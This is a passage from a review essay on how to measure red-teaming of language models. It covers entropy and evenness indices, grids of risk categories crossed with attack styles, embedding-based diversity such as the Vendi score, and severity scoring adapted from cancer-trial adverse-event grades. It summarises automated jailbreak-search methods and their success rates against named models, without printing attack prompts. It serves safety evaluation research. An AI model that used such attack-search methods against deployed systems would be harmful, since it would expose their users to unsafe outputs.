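He and colleagues go further and write that normalized entropy "heavily penalizes the omission of rare or obscure vulnerability categories", which would make a high score good evidence that a campaign had left nothing out. They reason that −ln p grows as a category's share p approaches zero. But the category contributes −p ln p to H, and p shrinks faster than −ln p grows. A category with a tenth of the findings contributes 0.230 to H, while one with a hundredth contributes 0.046.

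Suppose a list has 11 categories and a campaign's findings fall equally into ten of them, with none in the eleventh. H is then ln 10, and evenness is ln 10 / ln 11, or 0.960. If the eleventh category instead has 1% of the findings and the other ten have 9.9% each, evenness rises only to 0.974. Missing the category therefore lowers evenness by about 0.04 from its maximum of 1, and putting 1% of the findings there recovers about a third of that loss.

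He et al. are right that entropy is the more sensitive of their two indices. In the same example, the Gini-Simpson index rises only from 0.900 to 0.902, out of a possible 0.909. But neither index penalizes the omission heavily.

How much a missed category lowers evenness depends on the length of the list. The table gives the evenness of a campaign that misses one, two or three categories and spreads its findings equally over the rest. K is the number of listed categories, including the missed ones.

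| Listed categories (K) | One missed | Two missed | Three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.431 |
| 11 | 0.960 | 0.916 | 0.867 |
| 43 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.981 |

Missing one category lowers the score a lot when the list has only five, and He and colleagues' scores probably come from a list of that length. But a list that short is unlikely to have a separate entry for anything rare or obscure. On a list long enough to include such categories, missing one barely lowers the score.

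Rainbow's result shows the penalty on a real list. With no successes in two of the 11 categories, Rainbow could have scored at most 0.916, and it scored 0.892. The two empty categories therefore account for more than three quarters of its shortfall from a perfect score, and imbalance among the other nine accounts for the rest.

An evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell these two causes apart. A campaign with 22 findings in one category and seven in each of the other ten has reached all 11, but its evenness is 0.960, the same as that of the campaign that missed one. Most evaluators would want to know which had happened, and the simplest remedy is to report the number of categories without findings next to the evenness score.

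Every empty category on the list also carries the same penalty, however rare or obscure it is, and a kind of failure that nobody listed carries none. If K counted only the categories with findings, empty listed categories would carry no penalty either. Toh and colleagues count every listed category, and He and colleagues define K as the number of valid categories, which is the right choice if the aim is to reward breadth.

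### Other red-teaming work that uses these indices

Most red-teaming researchers measure variety in other ways. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), Yun and colleagues list the popular measures for automated attackers as the overlap in wording between prompts and the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They found that embedding distance can mislead, because prompts from earlier methods had a fairly high average distance but were concentrated in a few hazard categories. For example, three sample prompts from one earlier method all concerned privacy, while three from their new method concerned violent crime, privacy and hate.

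Yun and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called categorical distance. They represent each prompt by a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of its category, then average the cosine distance between pairs of prompts. The distance is 0 for two prompts in the same category and 1 otherwise, so the average is the share of pairs whose categories differ, which is the Gini-Simpson index under another name. Such duplication is common in the wider field, according to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025), which found over 40 diversity measures with over 60 names in 167 papers. Shannon-Wiener entropy is the main measure in one of the survey's seven families.

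Yun and colleagues use 11 hazard categories plus one for prompts that do no harm, so failed attacks can raise the score. An attacker would score 0.5 if half its prompts failed and the other half all fell into one hazard category. Leaving out the failures would reduce the score to zero. Yun and colleagues plot the measure against the share of prompts that succeed, which makes this inflation easier to spot.

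Other researchers apply entropy to attack tactics instead of kinds of harm. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained together with a defender had an entropy of 2.20 bits, compared with 0.90 for one trained alone. The paper also converts entropy to an effective number, as ecologists recommend. The two results are equivalent to using about 4.6 and 1.9 equally common tactics, so even the more varied attacker relied on a small part of the list.

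*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* offers both a good example of the case for evenness and a counterexample. It sorted successful attacks into eight families, including "other", and calculated evenness by dividing the entropy by ln 8. In the first of its three runs, evenness was between 0.47 and 0.74 for the first 20 updates of the attacker, then fell to between 0.29 and 0.38 for the last four, when one family accounted for 79% to 85% of successes. Over the whole run, the first-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 73%. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady progress and missed the narrowing.

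But evenness did not fall this way in the other two runs. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.65 in one and between 0.60 and 0.71 in the other. The diversity ratio described earlier, which is based on the distance between the attacks' embeddings, ended at nearly the same low level in all three runs. In those two runs the attacks were becoming more alike without concentrating in one family, and evenness did not reflect this because it treats all attacks in a family as identical. Yun and colleagues found the reverse, with a high embedding distance but concentrated categories. Each measure can therefore miss narrowing that the other detects, which is a good reason to report both.

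Evenness can also describe a set of tests before anyone runs them. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) reports an evenness of 0.925 across nine attack classes for the 109 vulnerability scenarios behind a cybersecurity benchmark. Wan uses this figure to describe the benchmark's contents, not to prove coverage. This is sensible because the figure depends on which scenarios the designer selected and would be the same if every attack failed.

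None of this work appears to draw on the trial index. Ruby Teaming, ASPIRE and Active Attacks do not cite Paranjpe and Gore or any other work on clinical trials. He et al. call their normalized entropy "Pielou's Evenness Index", after the ecologist E. C. Pielou, which suggests that they took the measure from ecology.

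## The case for counting distinct failures or measuring their distance

Ruby Teaming and ASPIRE are unusual in using evenness. Most red-teamers who want to show breadth either count the kinds of failure they have found or measure how different their prompts are from one another.

### Filling a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues brought the standard way of counting to red-teaming in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the method that Toh and colleagues later compared with their own. They crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles to make an archive of 100 cells, each holding one prompt. When the search produces a new prompt for a cell, a judge model compares the target's responses to the new and old prompts, and the search keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe response. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against two small Llama models and 98% worked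 against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, though all four models are now several generations old.

The main advantage of a count is that it exposes gaps. In a grid of 100 cells, an average success rate of 50% could mean that half the attempts worked in every cell, or that every attempt worked in half the cells and none worked in the rest. The number of cells with at least one success is 100 in the first case and 50 in the second, and the grid shows which cells are empty. Evenness would still be 0.977 if a campaign missed ten cells and spread its findings equally over the other 90.

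A weakness of counting distinct categories is that each one counts once however many findings it holds. A campaign with 91 findings in one category and one in each of nine others reaches ten categories, the same as a campaign with ten findings in each. But the first campaign's evenness is 0.22, and its effective number of categories is 1.65.

Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell, so this cannot happen there. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed that limit and kept every prompt that a judge scored above a threshold. Against Ministral 8B, it kept 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting prompts, the success rate rose from 54% to 87%.

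Dang and colleagues also report that diversity stayed at 0.84. Their score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many words the prompts share. Self-BLEU takes a lot of computation for thousands of prompts, so they calculated it on a version of the archive cut to one prompt per cell. The 0.84 therefore describes at most 100 prompts and doesn't measure how alike the other 10,000 are. With about 104 prompts per cell on average, it again matters whether the prompts are concentrated in a few cells. An evaluator could measure this by calculating evenness from the number of prompts in each cell.

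A count also depends on what qualifies as a filled cell. Samvelyan and colleagues define coverage as the share of non-empty cells, so a cell counts even if its prompt doesn't work. The count also depends on the grid's axes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* uses a grid of strategy type by encoding method, with no axis for kinds of harm, so even a full grid would not show how many kinds of harm the attacks reached.

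Even when only successes count, one mistake by the judge can fill a cell. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, 100 failed attempts in a cell have a 99.4% chance of filling it. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, an automated judge passed every prompt in the archive for all four target models, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94% of them.

A full grid can also contain near copies of the same prompt. The risk categories overlap, so one effective prompt can fill many cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discard a new prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from. When they switched this filter off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures similarity by comparing the prompts with one another, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Evenness would not have revealed the repetition,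 since 99 equally filled cells out of 100 score 0.998.

### From average distance to the Vendi score

Word overlap is a crude measure of similarity because two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. Many researchers therefore compare embeddings, usually by cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance is the average over every pair. *PersonaTeaming* takes its main diversity score from RainbowPlus and adds embedding distances as a further check.

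Measuring the distance between failures doesn't require a list of categories, so it can detect variety within a category and kinds of failure that nobody thought to list. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, for example, distance fell in all three runs, while evenness fell sharply in only one.

But distance also depends on factors that have little to do with variety, such as attack length. In the same experiment, longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training, and training made the attacks longer. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the estimated loss of diversity from 36–40% to 28–33%, so length may account for about a fifth of the apparent loss.

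Mean distance also rises more slowly as variety grows. If a large campaign's findings are split equally among m groups that have nothing in common, the mean distance is 1 − 1/m, which is the Gini-Simpson index. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 16 to 32 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.97.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, doubles in both cases. To calculate it, choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly unlike ones. Put the similarity of every pair of the n items into an n × n matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and divide the matrix by n. Then find its eigenvalues, which describe how the collection divides among independent directions of variation. They sum to 1, as category shares do, and none is negative as long as the similarity function meets a standard technical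 condition (positive semidefiniteness). The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For example, suppose findings A and B have similarity s, and a third finding, C, has similarity 0 to both. Before division, the similarity matrix has the rows (1, s, 0), (s, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 + s, 1 − s and 1. Dividing these by three gives the values in the table.

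| Similarity of A and B | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.500, 0.167, 0.333 | 2.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.600, 0.067, 0.333 | 2.35 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 1.89 | 0.67 |

In the last row, A and B are identical, and the two nonzero eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, the shares of a category with two findings and a category with one. The Vendi score is then exp(H), or 1.89. For any number of categories, the Vendi score equals exp(H) if findings are identical within each category and wholly unlike across categories. Under those assumptions, the earlier campaign of 100 findings has a Vendi score of 3.18, its effective number of categories. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the result to the other Hill numbers, so an evaluator can again choose how much weight to give rare items.

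Real findings satisfy neither assumption, and Friedman and Dieng's work shows how much the first one matters. If the categories are completely dissimilar but the findings within them vary, the Vendi score is exp(H) multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within each category. Suppose the 60 findings in category A were as varied as four completely different weaknesses, while each of the other categories contained only one weakness. The score would be 3.18 × 4^0.6, about 7.3. H would be the same whether the 60 findings were varied or identical, because it depends only on the share of findings in each category.

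The Vendi score can also distinguish campaigns that have the same mean distance. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with shapes and colors, but the example works equally well with harms and attack styles. Suppose two campaigns each have four findings, covering two harms and two styles, and that findings sharing only a harm or only a style have a similarity of 0.5. In the first campaign, each harm appears with its own style, so there are two combinations, each found twice. The second campaign finds all four combinations. The mean distance is 0.67 for both, and evenness across harms is 1 for both. The Vendi score is 2.00 for the first and 2.83 for the second. A grid of harms and styles also separates them, because the first campaign fills two cells and the second fills four.

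### How well embedding measures work

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures, including these two. They built collections of 10,000 items and changed one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly.

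Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. Su and colleagues advise against using it. On those sentences, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77, and graph entropy, the best measure, reached 0.88. The results also depended on which model produced the embeddings. Attack prompts may give different results from encyclopedia sentences, but they are unlikely to be easier to measure.

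None of the 21 measures responded to only one of the three properties. If a campaign's Vendi score rises, the testers may have found more kinds of failure, spread their findings more evenly or found failures that differ more from one another. An evaluator would need the category counts to find out which.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* raises a more basic objection, that variety in embeddings does not necessarily mean variety in risk category or attack style. Two prompts could request the same harmful content, one in a story about a hospital and the other in one about a spaceship. Their embeddings might be far apart even though both exposed the same weakness.

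The paper therefore returns to the grid, crossing 14 risk categories with a list of attack styles, and trains several attackers to produce prompts for particular cells. These attackers filled 97% of the cells against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 81% and 58% for attackers trained with two other methods. The comparison is partly circular because those methods did not reward attackers for filling the grid.

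The same results also show why coverage should be reported with a measure of success, since it counted every cell that contained a prompt, even a weak one. The paper's second measure, the QD-Score, adds up a classifier's ratings of how harmful the responses are across the grid. An attacker trained only by imitating examples filled 75% of the cells and had a QD-Score of 64.0, while the attacker that filled 58% had a QD-Score of 64.4.

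### Separate scores for coverage and diversity

*Jailbreak-Zero*, by Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University (2026), uses both approaches but keeps the results separate. It defines coverage as the share of safety policies for which more than 10% of the generated prompts succeed, after removing prompts that are too similar in wording. The number of prompts per policy is fixed, which matters because a count, unlike evenness, tends to rise with effort. The 10% threshold prevents a few judging errors from making a policy look covered. To score diversity, the paper clusters embeddings to find the distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy, then averages the number of topics over policies.

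The table gives results for one attacker model against Llama 3.1 8B, with 14 policies.

| Training of the attacker | Policies covered | Average success rate | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| Random sample of prompts | 13 | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Some similar prompts removed | 13 | 54.9% | 216.1 |
| More similar prompts removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346.4 |
| As above, plus training for realistic wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321.0 |

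The first row shows how an average can hide gaps. The average success rate was 21.1%, but five of the 14 policies were below the 10% threshold.

Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage and diversity, because an attacker can raise its success rate by relying on a few effective strategies and topics. The table shows this trade-off, but it is lopsided. Removing more of the similar prompts nearly doubled the number of topics and lost only one policy and 3.7 points of success rate. Removing fewer of them raised the number of topics by 19% without losing any policies. Training can also improve both scores at once, as the first and last rows show.

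They suggest prioritizing coverage when the aim is to discover risks and diversity when it is to produce safety training data. This division is sensible, and neither score could replace the other. An evaluator who saw only the number of topics would rank the untrained attacker above the one trained on a random sample, even though the untrained attacker covered four fewer policies.

### Does variety make better training data?

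Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 of their archives. The success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, the success rate reached 39%, so the first test had overstated the model's safety. They did not train a model on less varied prompts for comparison, so the improvement cannot be attributed to variety.

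Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested variety more directly in *TRIDENT*. They built a set of harmful requests paired with safe replies and had GPT-4o mini sort the requests into 100 kinds of malicious intent. The new set's entropy was 6.21, compared with 5.08 to 5.56 for six existing sets. These figures must be in bits, because the maximum for 100 categories in natural units is 4.61. In effective numbers, the new set was as varied as one with 74 equally common intents, and the others were as varied as sets with between 34 and 47.

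Wu and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each set. For their own set, they used a version with varied attack tactics added. Across seven test suites, attacks succeeded an average of 7.3% of the time against the copy trained on their set and 10.4% against the copy trained on the best existing set, WildBreak. The rate was 38.1% without this training.

Entropy predicted results poorly for the existing sets, though. Four of them came without replies, so Wu and colleagues generated replies the same way for all four, which leaves the requests as the main difference. WildChat had the highest entropy of the four but the worst result, with attacks succeeding 16.6% of the time. The attack success rate was 13.0% for AttaQ, which had the lowest entropy.

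The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' ablations, which reduce one kind of variety while holding the others as constant as possible. Wu and colleagues made two training sets with less varied wording, one by rewriting requests in simpler words and the other by selecting requests that resembled each other. Attacks succeeded about 19% of the time against models trained on either set, compared with 12.3% against models trained on the original wording.

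Varied attack tactics seemed to help even more. Attack success averaged 10.0% after training on a mixture of tactics, compared with 19.9% and 23.9% after training on two sets that each used a single method. But the mixture's results match those in the main comparison on all five test suites shared by the two experiments, so Wu and colleagues may have reused the model from that comparison instead of training one on matched examples.

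The third ablation, the most relevant to breadth, compared a model trained on requests from only two categories of intent with one trained on requests from all 14. The two-category model did slightly better on those two categories and worse on the others. This supports the case for finding many kinds of failure, since a developer cannot rely on training in one category to protect the rest.

Wu and colleagues' result does not show that the training examples need to be evenly spread across categories. To test that, they would have had to compare a lopsided set covering all 14 categories with a balanced one of the same size. Their result supports counting the categories reached more than it supports measuring evenness among them.

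## The case for scoring severity directly

Suppose one red team finds 100 ways to make a chatbot swear, and another finds 100 ways to make it help a poisoner. Evenness ignores severity, so both campaigns could get the same score, and counting the kinds of failure might not distinguish them either. On a competing view, a safety summary should first state how much harm the testers found, and then how broad their findings were.

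Medical researchers run into this problem whenever they pool different harms. In *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Av‐Gay, Parajulee and colleagues (2024) planned to compare surgery at rural and larger hospitals in British Columbia. Complications were so rare that the researchers had to combine them into one rate, in which a stroke counts the same as a reopened wound. They warn that the combined rate ignores severity and recommend publishing the rate of each complication next to it. Cancer researchers build severity into the score itself.

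### Grades 1 to 5

Cancer trials grade adverse events with a standard list that the US National Cancer Institute developed with the FDA, the US drug regulator. The current edition, *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), defines up to five grades for each type of event. According to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, the FDA and its European counterpart rely on these grades, and each grade has a usual consequence for treatment.

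| Grade | General meaning | Anemia (hemoglobin, g/dL) | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with few or no symptoms | Below normal, down to 10 | Continue the drug and monitor |
| 2 | Moderate; may limit tasks such as shopping | 8 to 10 | Consider a pause |
| 3 | Severe; may require hospital care or limit self-care | Below 8, or needs a transfusion | Pause, then lower the dose or switch |
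| 4 | Life-threatening | Life-threatening | Stop for good or switch |
| 5 | Death | Death | |

Some event types skip grades. Fever with a very low white-cell count starts at grade 3 because it is never mild, and lymph node pain stops at grade 3 because it doesn't kill. This helps make grade 3 events roughly comparable across types.

Regulators distinguish severity from seriousness. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), an international guideline, uses "severe" for the intensity of an event, so a headache can be severe without being medically important. An event is serious if it causes death, lasting disability or a birth defect, threatens life, or requires or prolongs a hospital stay. Doctors can also judge other important events to be serious.

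How quickly a company must report a drug reaction depends on the reaction's seriousness, not its severity. The company has 15 days to tell regulators about a reaction that is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, or seven days if the reaction is also fatal or life-threatening. A single case triggers the deadline however the other events are distributed, so the rule clearly puts harm before breadth.

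### Adding up the harm

Le-Rademacher, Hillman and colleagues (2020), in *Adverse Event Burden Score*, proposed a weighted sum. Before looking at the data, researchers choose a weight w(k, g) for each type of event k at each grade g. For each treatment cycle t, they add up the weights of everything the patient experienced:

B(t) = Σ w(k, g) · Y(k, g, t)

Here Y is 1 if the patient had that event at that grade in that cycle, and 0 otherwise. Adding B(t) over all cycles gives the patient's total burden, and dividing that total by the number of cycles gives the average burden. Le-Rademacher and colleagues prefer the average when patients are likely to leave treatment early, since a patient who stops after two cycles has had less time to accumulate events.

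In their own analyses, the weight equals the grade for grades 1 to 4, and death (grade 5) has a weight of 10. They wanted death to count for twice its grade without overwhelming the other grades.

Ana and Ben are two invented patients. Ana has three grade 2 events in each of two cycles, all of different types. Her burden is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 in each cycle, for a total of 12 and an average of 6. Ben has one grade 4 event and two grade 1 events in his first cycle, then stops treatment. His burden is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so his total and average are both 6. Only Ben's life was in danger, but his average is the same as Ana's and his total is half of hers.

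### Starting from the worst event

The toxicity index would rank Ben as the worse case. To calculate it, put a patient's grades in descending order, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The worst event counts in full. Divide each later grade by the product of one plus every grade before it, then add everything up:

TI = x₁ + x₂ / (1 + x₁) + x₃ / [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)] + …

Ben's grades are 4, 1 and 1, so his index is 4 + 1/5 + 1/10, or 4.30. Ana's index is 2 + 2/3 + 2/9 + 2/27 + 2/81 + 2/243, or 2.996. Even an endless run of grade 2 events would only approach 3, so the whole-number part is always the worst grade. The decimals separate patients who share a worst grade. A patient whose only event was grade 4 would score 4.00, just below Ben, and a patient with two grade 4 events would score 4.80.

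| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Worst grade | 2 | 4 |
| Average grade | 2 | 2 |
| Total burden | 12 | 6 |
| Average burden per cycle | 6 | 6 |
| Toxicity index | 2.996 | 4.30 |

Razaee, Amini and colleagues (2020), in *On the properties of the toxicity index and its statistical efficiency*, proved that the toxicity index always ranks patients by their event counts at the highest grade where those counts differ. The average grade can reverse this order. A patient with six grade 1 events and two grade 2 events has more events at both grades than a patient with two grade 1 events and one grade 2 event, but has a lower average grade (1.25 against 1.33).

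The index is easy to misread after rounding. In an invented example, Razaee and colleagues list three patients with a score of 5, the grade for death, although their worst events were grade 4 and their true scores were slightly below 5.

### What the scores found in real trials

Le-Rademacher and colleagues applied the burden score to two completed trials. In the first, lung cancer patients took either carboxyaminotriazole, which proved ineffective, or a placebo. The median of the patients' average burdens was 5.0 on the drug and 2.8 on placebo. A difference was already apparent from nausea alone, which had affected 62% of patients on the drug and 30% on placebo. But most side effects were grade 1 or 2, so a report limited to grade 3 and above would have left them out.

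The burden score showed how patients fared over time in a way that a table of each patient's worst grade would not. The mean burden on the drug fell from 6.2 in the first cycle to 1.7 in the fifth. This does not necessarily mean that patients were getting used to the drug, because the number still on it fell from 85 to 16, and those with the heaviest burdens tended to leave early. Patients who stopped because of adverse events or by choice had mean burdens of 8 to 9 per cycle, compared with 2 to 5 for those who stopped for other reasons, mainly because their cancer progressed.

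The second trial tested sorafenib against desmoid tumors, which grow slowly and are not malignant. The median burden was 3.6 on sorafenib and 2.0 on placebo. A simpler summary had already shown much the same difference, with grade 3 or 4 events in 47% of patients on sorafenib and 25% on placebo. But sorafenib also delayed progression, and a larger share of patients stayed on it for 15 cycles, so a higher burden does not by itself make a treatment worse.

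The evidence for the toxicity index is somewhat stronger because it comes from a direct comparison with simpler scores. Gresham, Diniz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Treatment Tolerability in Cancer Clinical Trials Using the Toxicity Index*, reanalyzed 4,560 adverse events in 1,558 patients with rectal cancer, some of whom had received oxaliplatin on top of standard chemotherapy and radiation. A patient on fluorouracil plus oxaliplatin had about a 62% chance of having a higher index than one on fluorouracil alone, where 50% would mean no difference. By resampling the data, they estimated that a trial would need 95 patients to detect this difference with the toxicity index, 117 with the worst grade and 137 with the average grade.

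The toxicity index also showed a difference between two schedules of fluorouracil, seven days a week and five. The original report had compared the percentages of patients with grade 3 or 4 events and found no significant difference. With the toxicity index, the probability of a worse score on the seven-day schedule was 57% (p = 0.02). However, the trial had switched schedules partway through, so patients were not randomly assigned to a schedule. Gresham and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, but something else may have changed between the two periods. The same comparison for capecitabine, the trial's other standard drug, fell just short of statistical significance.

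Other researchers have since written about the toxicity index. *Patient Versus Clinician Reported Symptoms Agreement in Advanced Metastatic Bladder Cancer Patients* calculates it from both patients' and clinicians' grades, and *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score* discusses it as a recent way to summarize patient-reported symptoms.

### Grading what an AI system might do

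Some red-teamers also grade severity. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, expert annotators use a detailed rubric to score each confirmed vulnerability from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Severity is the potential real-world impact of exploiting the vulnerability. Breadth is how easily similar prompts trigger the same vulnerability, which differs from its meaning in earlier sections. Every finding in a campaign could therefore score 10 for breadth even if they all fell into one category.

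OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has a severity scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. The current version dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws, and adjusts it for ten factors that can amplify the risk from an agent. The calculation also accounts for the threat and any mitigations, and the final score falls into a severity band. The project's experts rank ten core risks by severity, with tool misuse first. OWASP intends the scores to help people decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it, much as doctors use a trial grade to decide whether to continue a drug.

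In a clinical trial, clinicians grade the severity of what happened to a patient. Under the FDA's guideline, an event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was actually at risk of death, not if a worse version of the event could have killed them. Red-teamers usually have to grade what could happen, because nobody acts on the dangerous answer in a test. They have to guess who would use the answer and whether it would work, which leaves more room for disagreement.

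### How well raters agree

Raters can agree well on how harmful an output is. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rated outputs from four models, and their agreement was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, more than half of the disagreements were between "refused" and "not at all harmful", a difference that would hardly affect a severity score.

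AI judges have done much worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had two frontier models from the same family grade the severity of 171 test cases involving AI-written clinical notes. The models had no rubric and agreed on 66% of the cases. Chance alone would produce about 59% agreement, so their Cohen's kappa, another scale where 0 is chance, was only 0.18.

A written rubric seems to help. When a clinician applied one to 12 findings, nine grades matched the existing ones and three were one grade away. The sample is small, and the test compared a person's grades with the existing ones rather than comparing the same two models' grades before and after they used the rubric. The rubric also pushed grades toward "critical", so raters might agree more closely and still be too harsh.

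*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated language models' errors on a nine-level scale. On 60,568 records, two AI judges reached a kappa of 0.29 or 0.37, depending on how much credit near misses received. Evaluators usually want more than 0.6 when the stakes are high. Agreement may have been low because nine levels are hard to tell apart. *ERRORQUAKE* partly attributes it to nine levels making chance agreement less likely, but that would by itself raise kappa. The judges also disagreed systematically about long, heavily hedged answers.

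Doctors have had decades of practice with official definitions, and their severity grades still vary. EORTC's *New international study shows access to patient-reported outcome data improves the consistency* (2026) describes a randomized trial with more than 1,000 cancer patients in ten countries. Clinicians who could see the patients' own symptom reports graded more consistently on 13 of 17 symptoms. The improvement was greatest for symptoms that are hard to observe, such as anxiety and memory problems. The equivalent for AI findings would be to give every rater the same evidence about consequences, such as whether the instructions in a response work.

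Disagreement between raters affects total burden and the toxicity index differently. Suppose a second rater gives Ben's worst event a 3 instead of a 4, and one of Ana's events a 3 instead of a 2. Ben's total burden falls from 6 to 5 and Ana's rises from 12 to 13, so Ana's is still higher. But Ben's toxicity index falls from 4.30 to 3.38 and Ana's rises from 2.996 to 3.75, which reverses their ranking. Random errors tend to cancel out in a sum over many findings, but the toxicity index depends heavily on the worst grade, so someone should check that grade carefully.

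### Who decides what counts as worse

Weights are value judgments, and Le-Rademacher and colleagues call theirs subjective. They recommend that researchers fix the weights in advance and, where simple grades won't do, agree on them with clinicians, patients and others with a stake in the result. Using a plain count is also a value judgment, because it gives a rash and a death the same weight. When weights are published, readers can at least substitute different ones and see whether the conclusion changes. Le-Rademacher and colleagues did not run this check.

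Using the grades as weights also assumes that a grade 4 event is exactly as bad as two grade 2 events. The grades are defined only as an ordering, which doesn't support that arithmetic. OWASP includes a statistical caveat about the same problem in its own system. The toxicity index needs no explicit weights, but it makes the strong assumption that no number of moderate events can be worse than one severe event.

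### Many mild failures or one catastrophe

The burden score, by contrast, can be higher for a patient with many low-grade events than for one who died, as two real patients in Le-Rademacher and colleagues' paper show. One had dozens of grade 1 and 2 events over three cycles, for a total burden of 59. The other died of respiratory failure in the second cycle, with a total of 27. Averaging over cycles narrows the gap to 19.7 against 13.5, but the patient who died still has the lower score. On the toxicity index, the first patient would score just under 3 and the second 5.66.

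A higher weight for death would fix this example. The patient who died would score higher if death had a weight above 42 on the total, or above about 22 on the average, and Le-Rademacher and colleagues allow scales up to 100. But a long enough list of mild events would still outscore a death at any fixed weight.

The worst grade can also mislead, for instance when a patient is choosing between two drugs. *Adverse event load, onset, and maximum grade* (2020) compared nausea and vomiting in patients on irinotecan and oxaliplatin. Grade 3 or 4 episodes affected 15.6% of patients on irinotecan and 7.6% on oxaliplatin, which makes irinotecan look much worse. But a measure of severity over the whole treatment was almost the same, 0.102 and 0.096, because nausea on oxaliplatin was milder and lasted longer.

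The better choice for red-teaming depends on whether harms of different grades can reasonably trade off against each other. A company that wants to reduce rude or misleading answers across millions of conversations can use a sum, since fewer bad answers of one kind can offset more of another. The QD-Score described earlier is already a sum of harm ratings. The total grows with the number of attempts, so evaluators should divide it by attempts, as trial researchers divide by cycles.

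Ranking from the worst finding down makes more sense for deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. The toxicity index would be of little use for a large campaign, because five grade 4 findings already bring it to 4.998. Evaluators can apply the same rule without the formula by comparing the number of findings at the top grade, then at the next grade down.

### What a severity total leaves out

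Neither score measures breadth. A burden of 12 could come from the same kind of moderate event occurring six times, which a developer could fix with one change, or from six different kinds, which might need six changes.

A low total can also result from a narrow search. If the testers never tried to get help with weapons, weapons add nothing to the score, and the model looks safer than it may be. The burden score has a similar gap in trials, where Le-Rademacher and colleagues assume that an unrecorded event outside the required checklist did not happen. Someone who puts severity first therefore still needs to know which categories the testers tried, including those where they found nothing.

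The simplest answer is to publish a table of the number of findings in each category at each severity grade, along with the number of attempts in each category. With 11 categories and five grades, the table has 55 cells plus a column for attempts. Readers can use it to calculate either severity score or the evenness, and to apply their own weights.

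## How the choice of categories changes the result

Evaluators have to draw up a list of categories before they can count findings by category, and there is no natural unit for it. One evaluator may file every leak of personal data under "privacy", while another has separate entries for addresses, medical records and passwords. They would get different values of the Shannon-Wiener index, H, from the same findings, and the difference can change which of two campaigns looks broader.

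### What splitting a category adds

Shannon's rule about successive choices gives the exact size of the effect. Suppose coarse category i holds a share wᵢ of all findings, and a fraction rᵢⱼ of those belongs to its fine category j. The fine category's share of all findings is then wᵢrᵢⱼ. The logarithm of that product is ln wᵢ + ln rᵢⱼ, and the fractions within each coarse category add up to 1, so H separates into two parts:

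H(fine) = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ − Σ wᵢ Σ rᵢⱼ ln rᵢⱼ = H(coarse) + Σ wᵢ H(within i)

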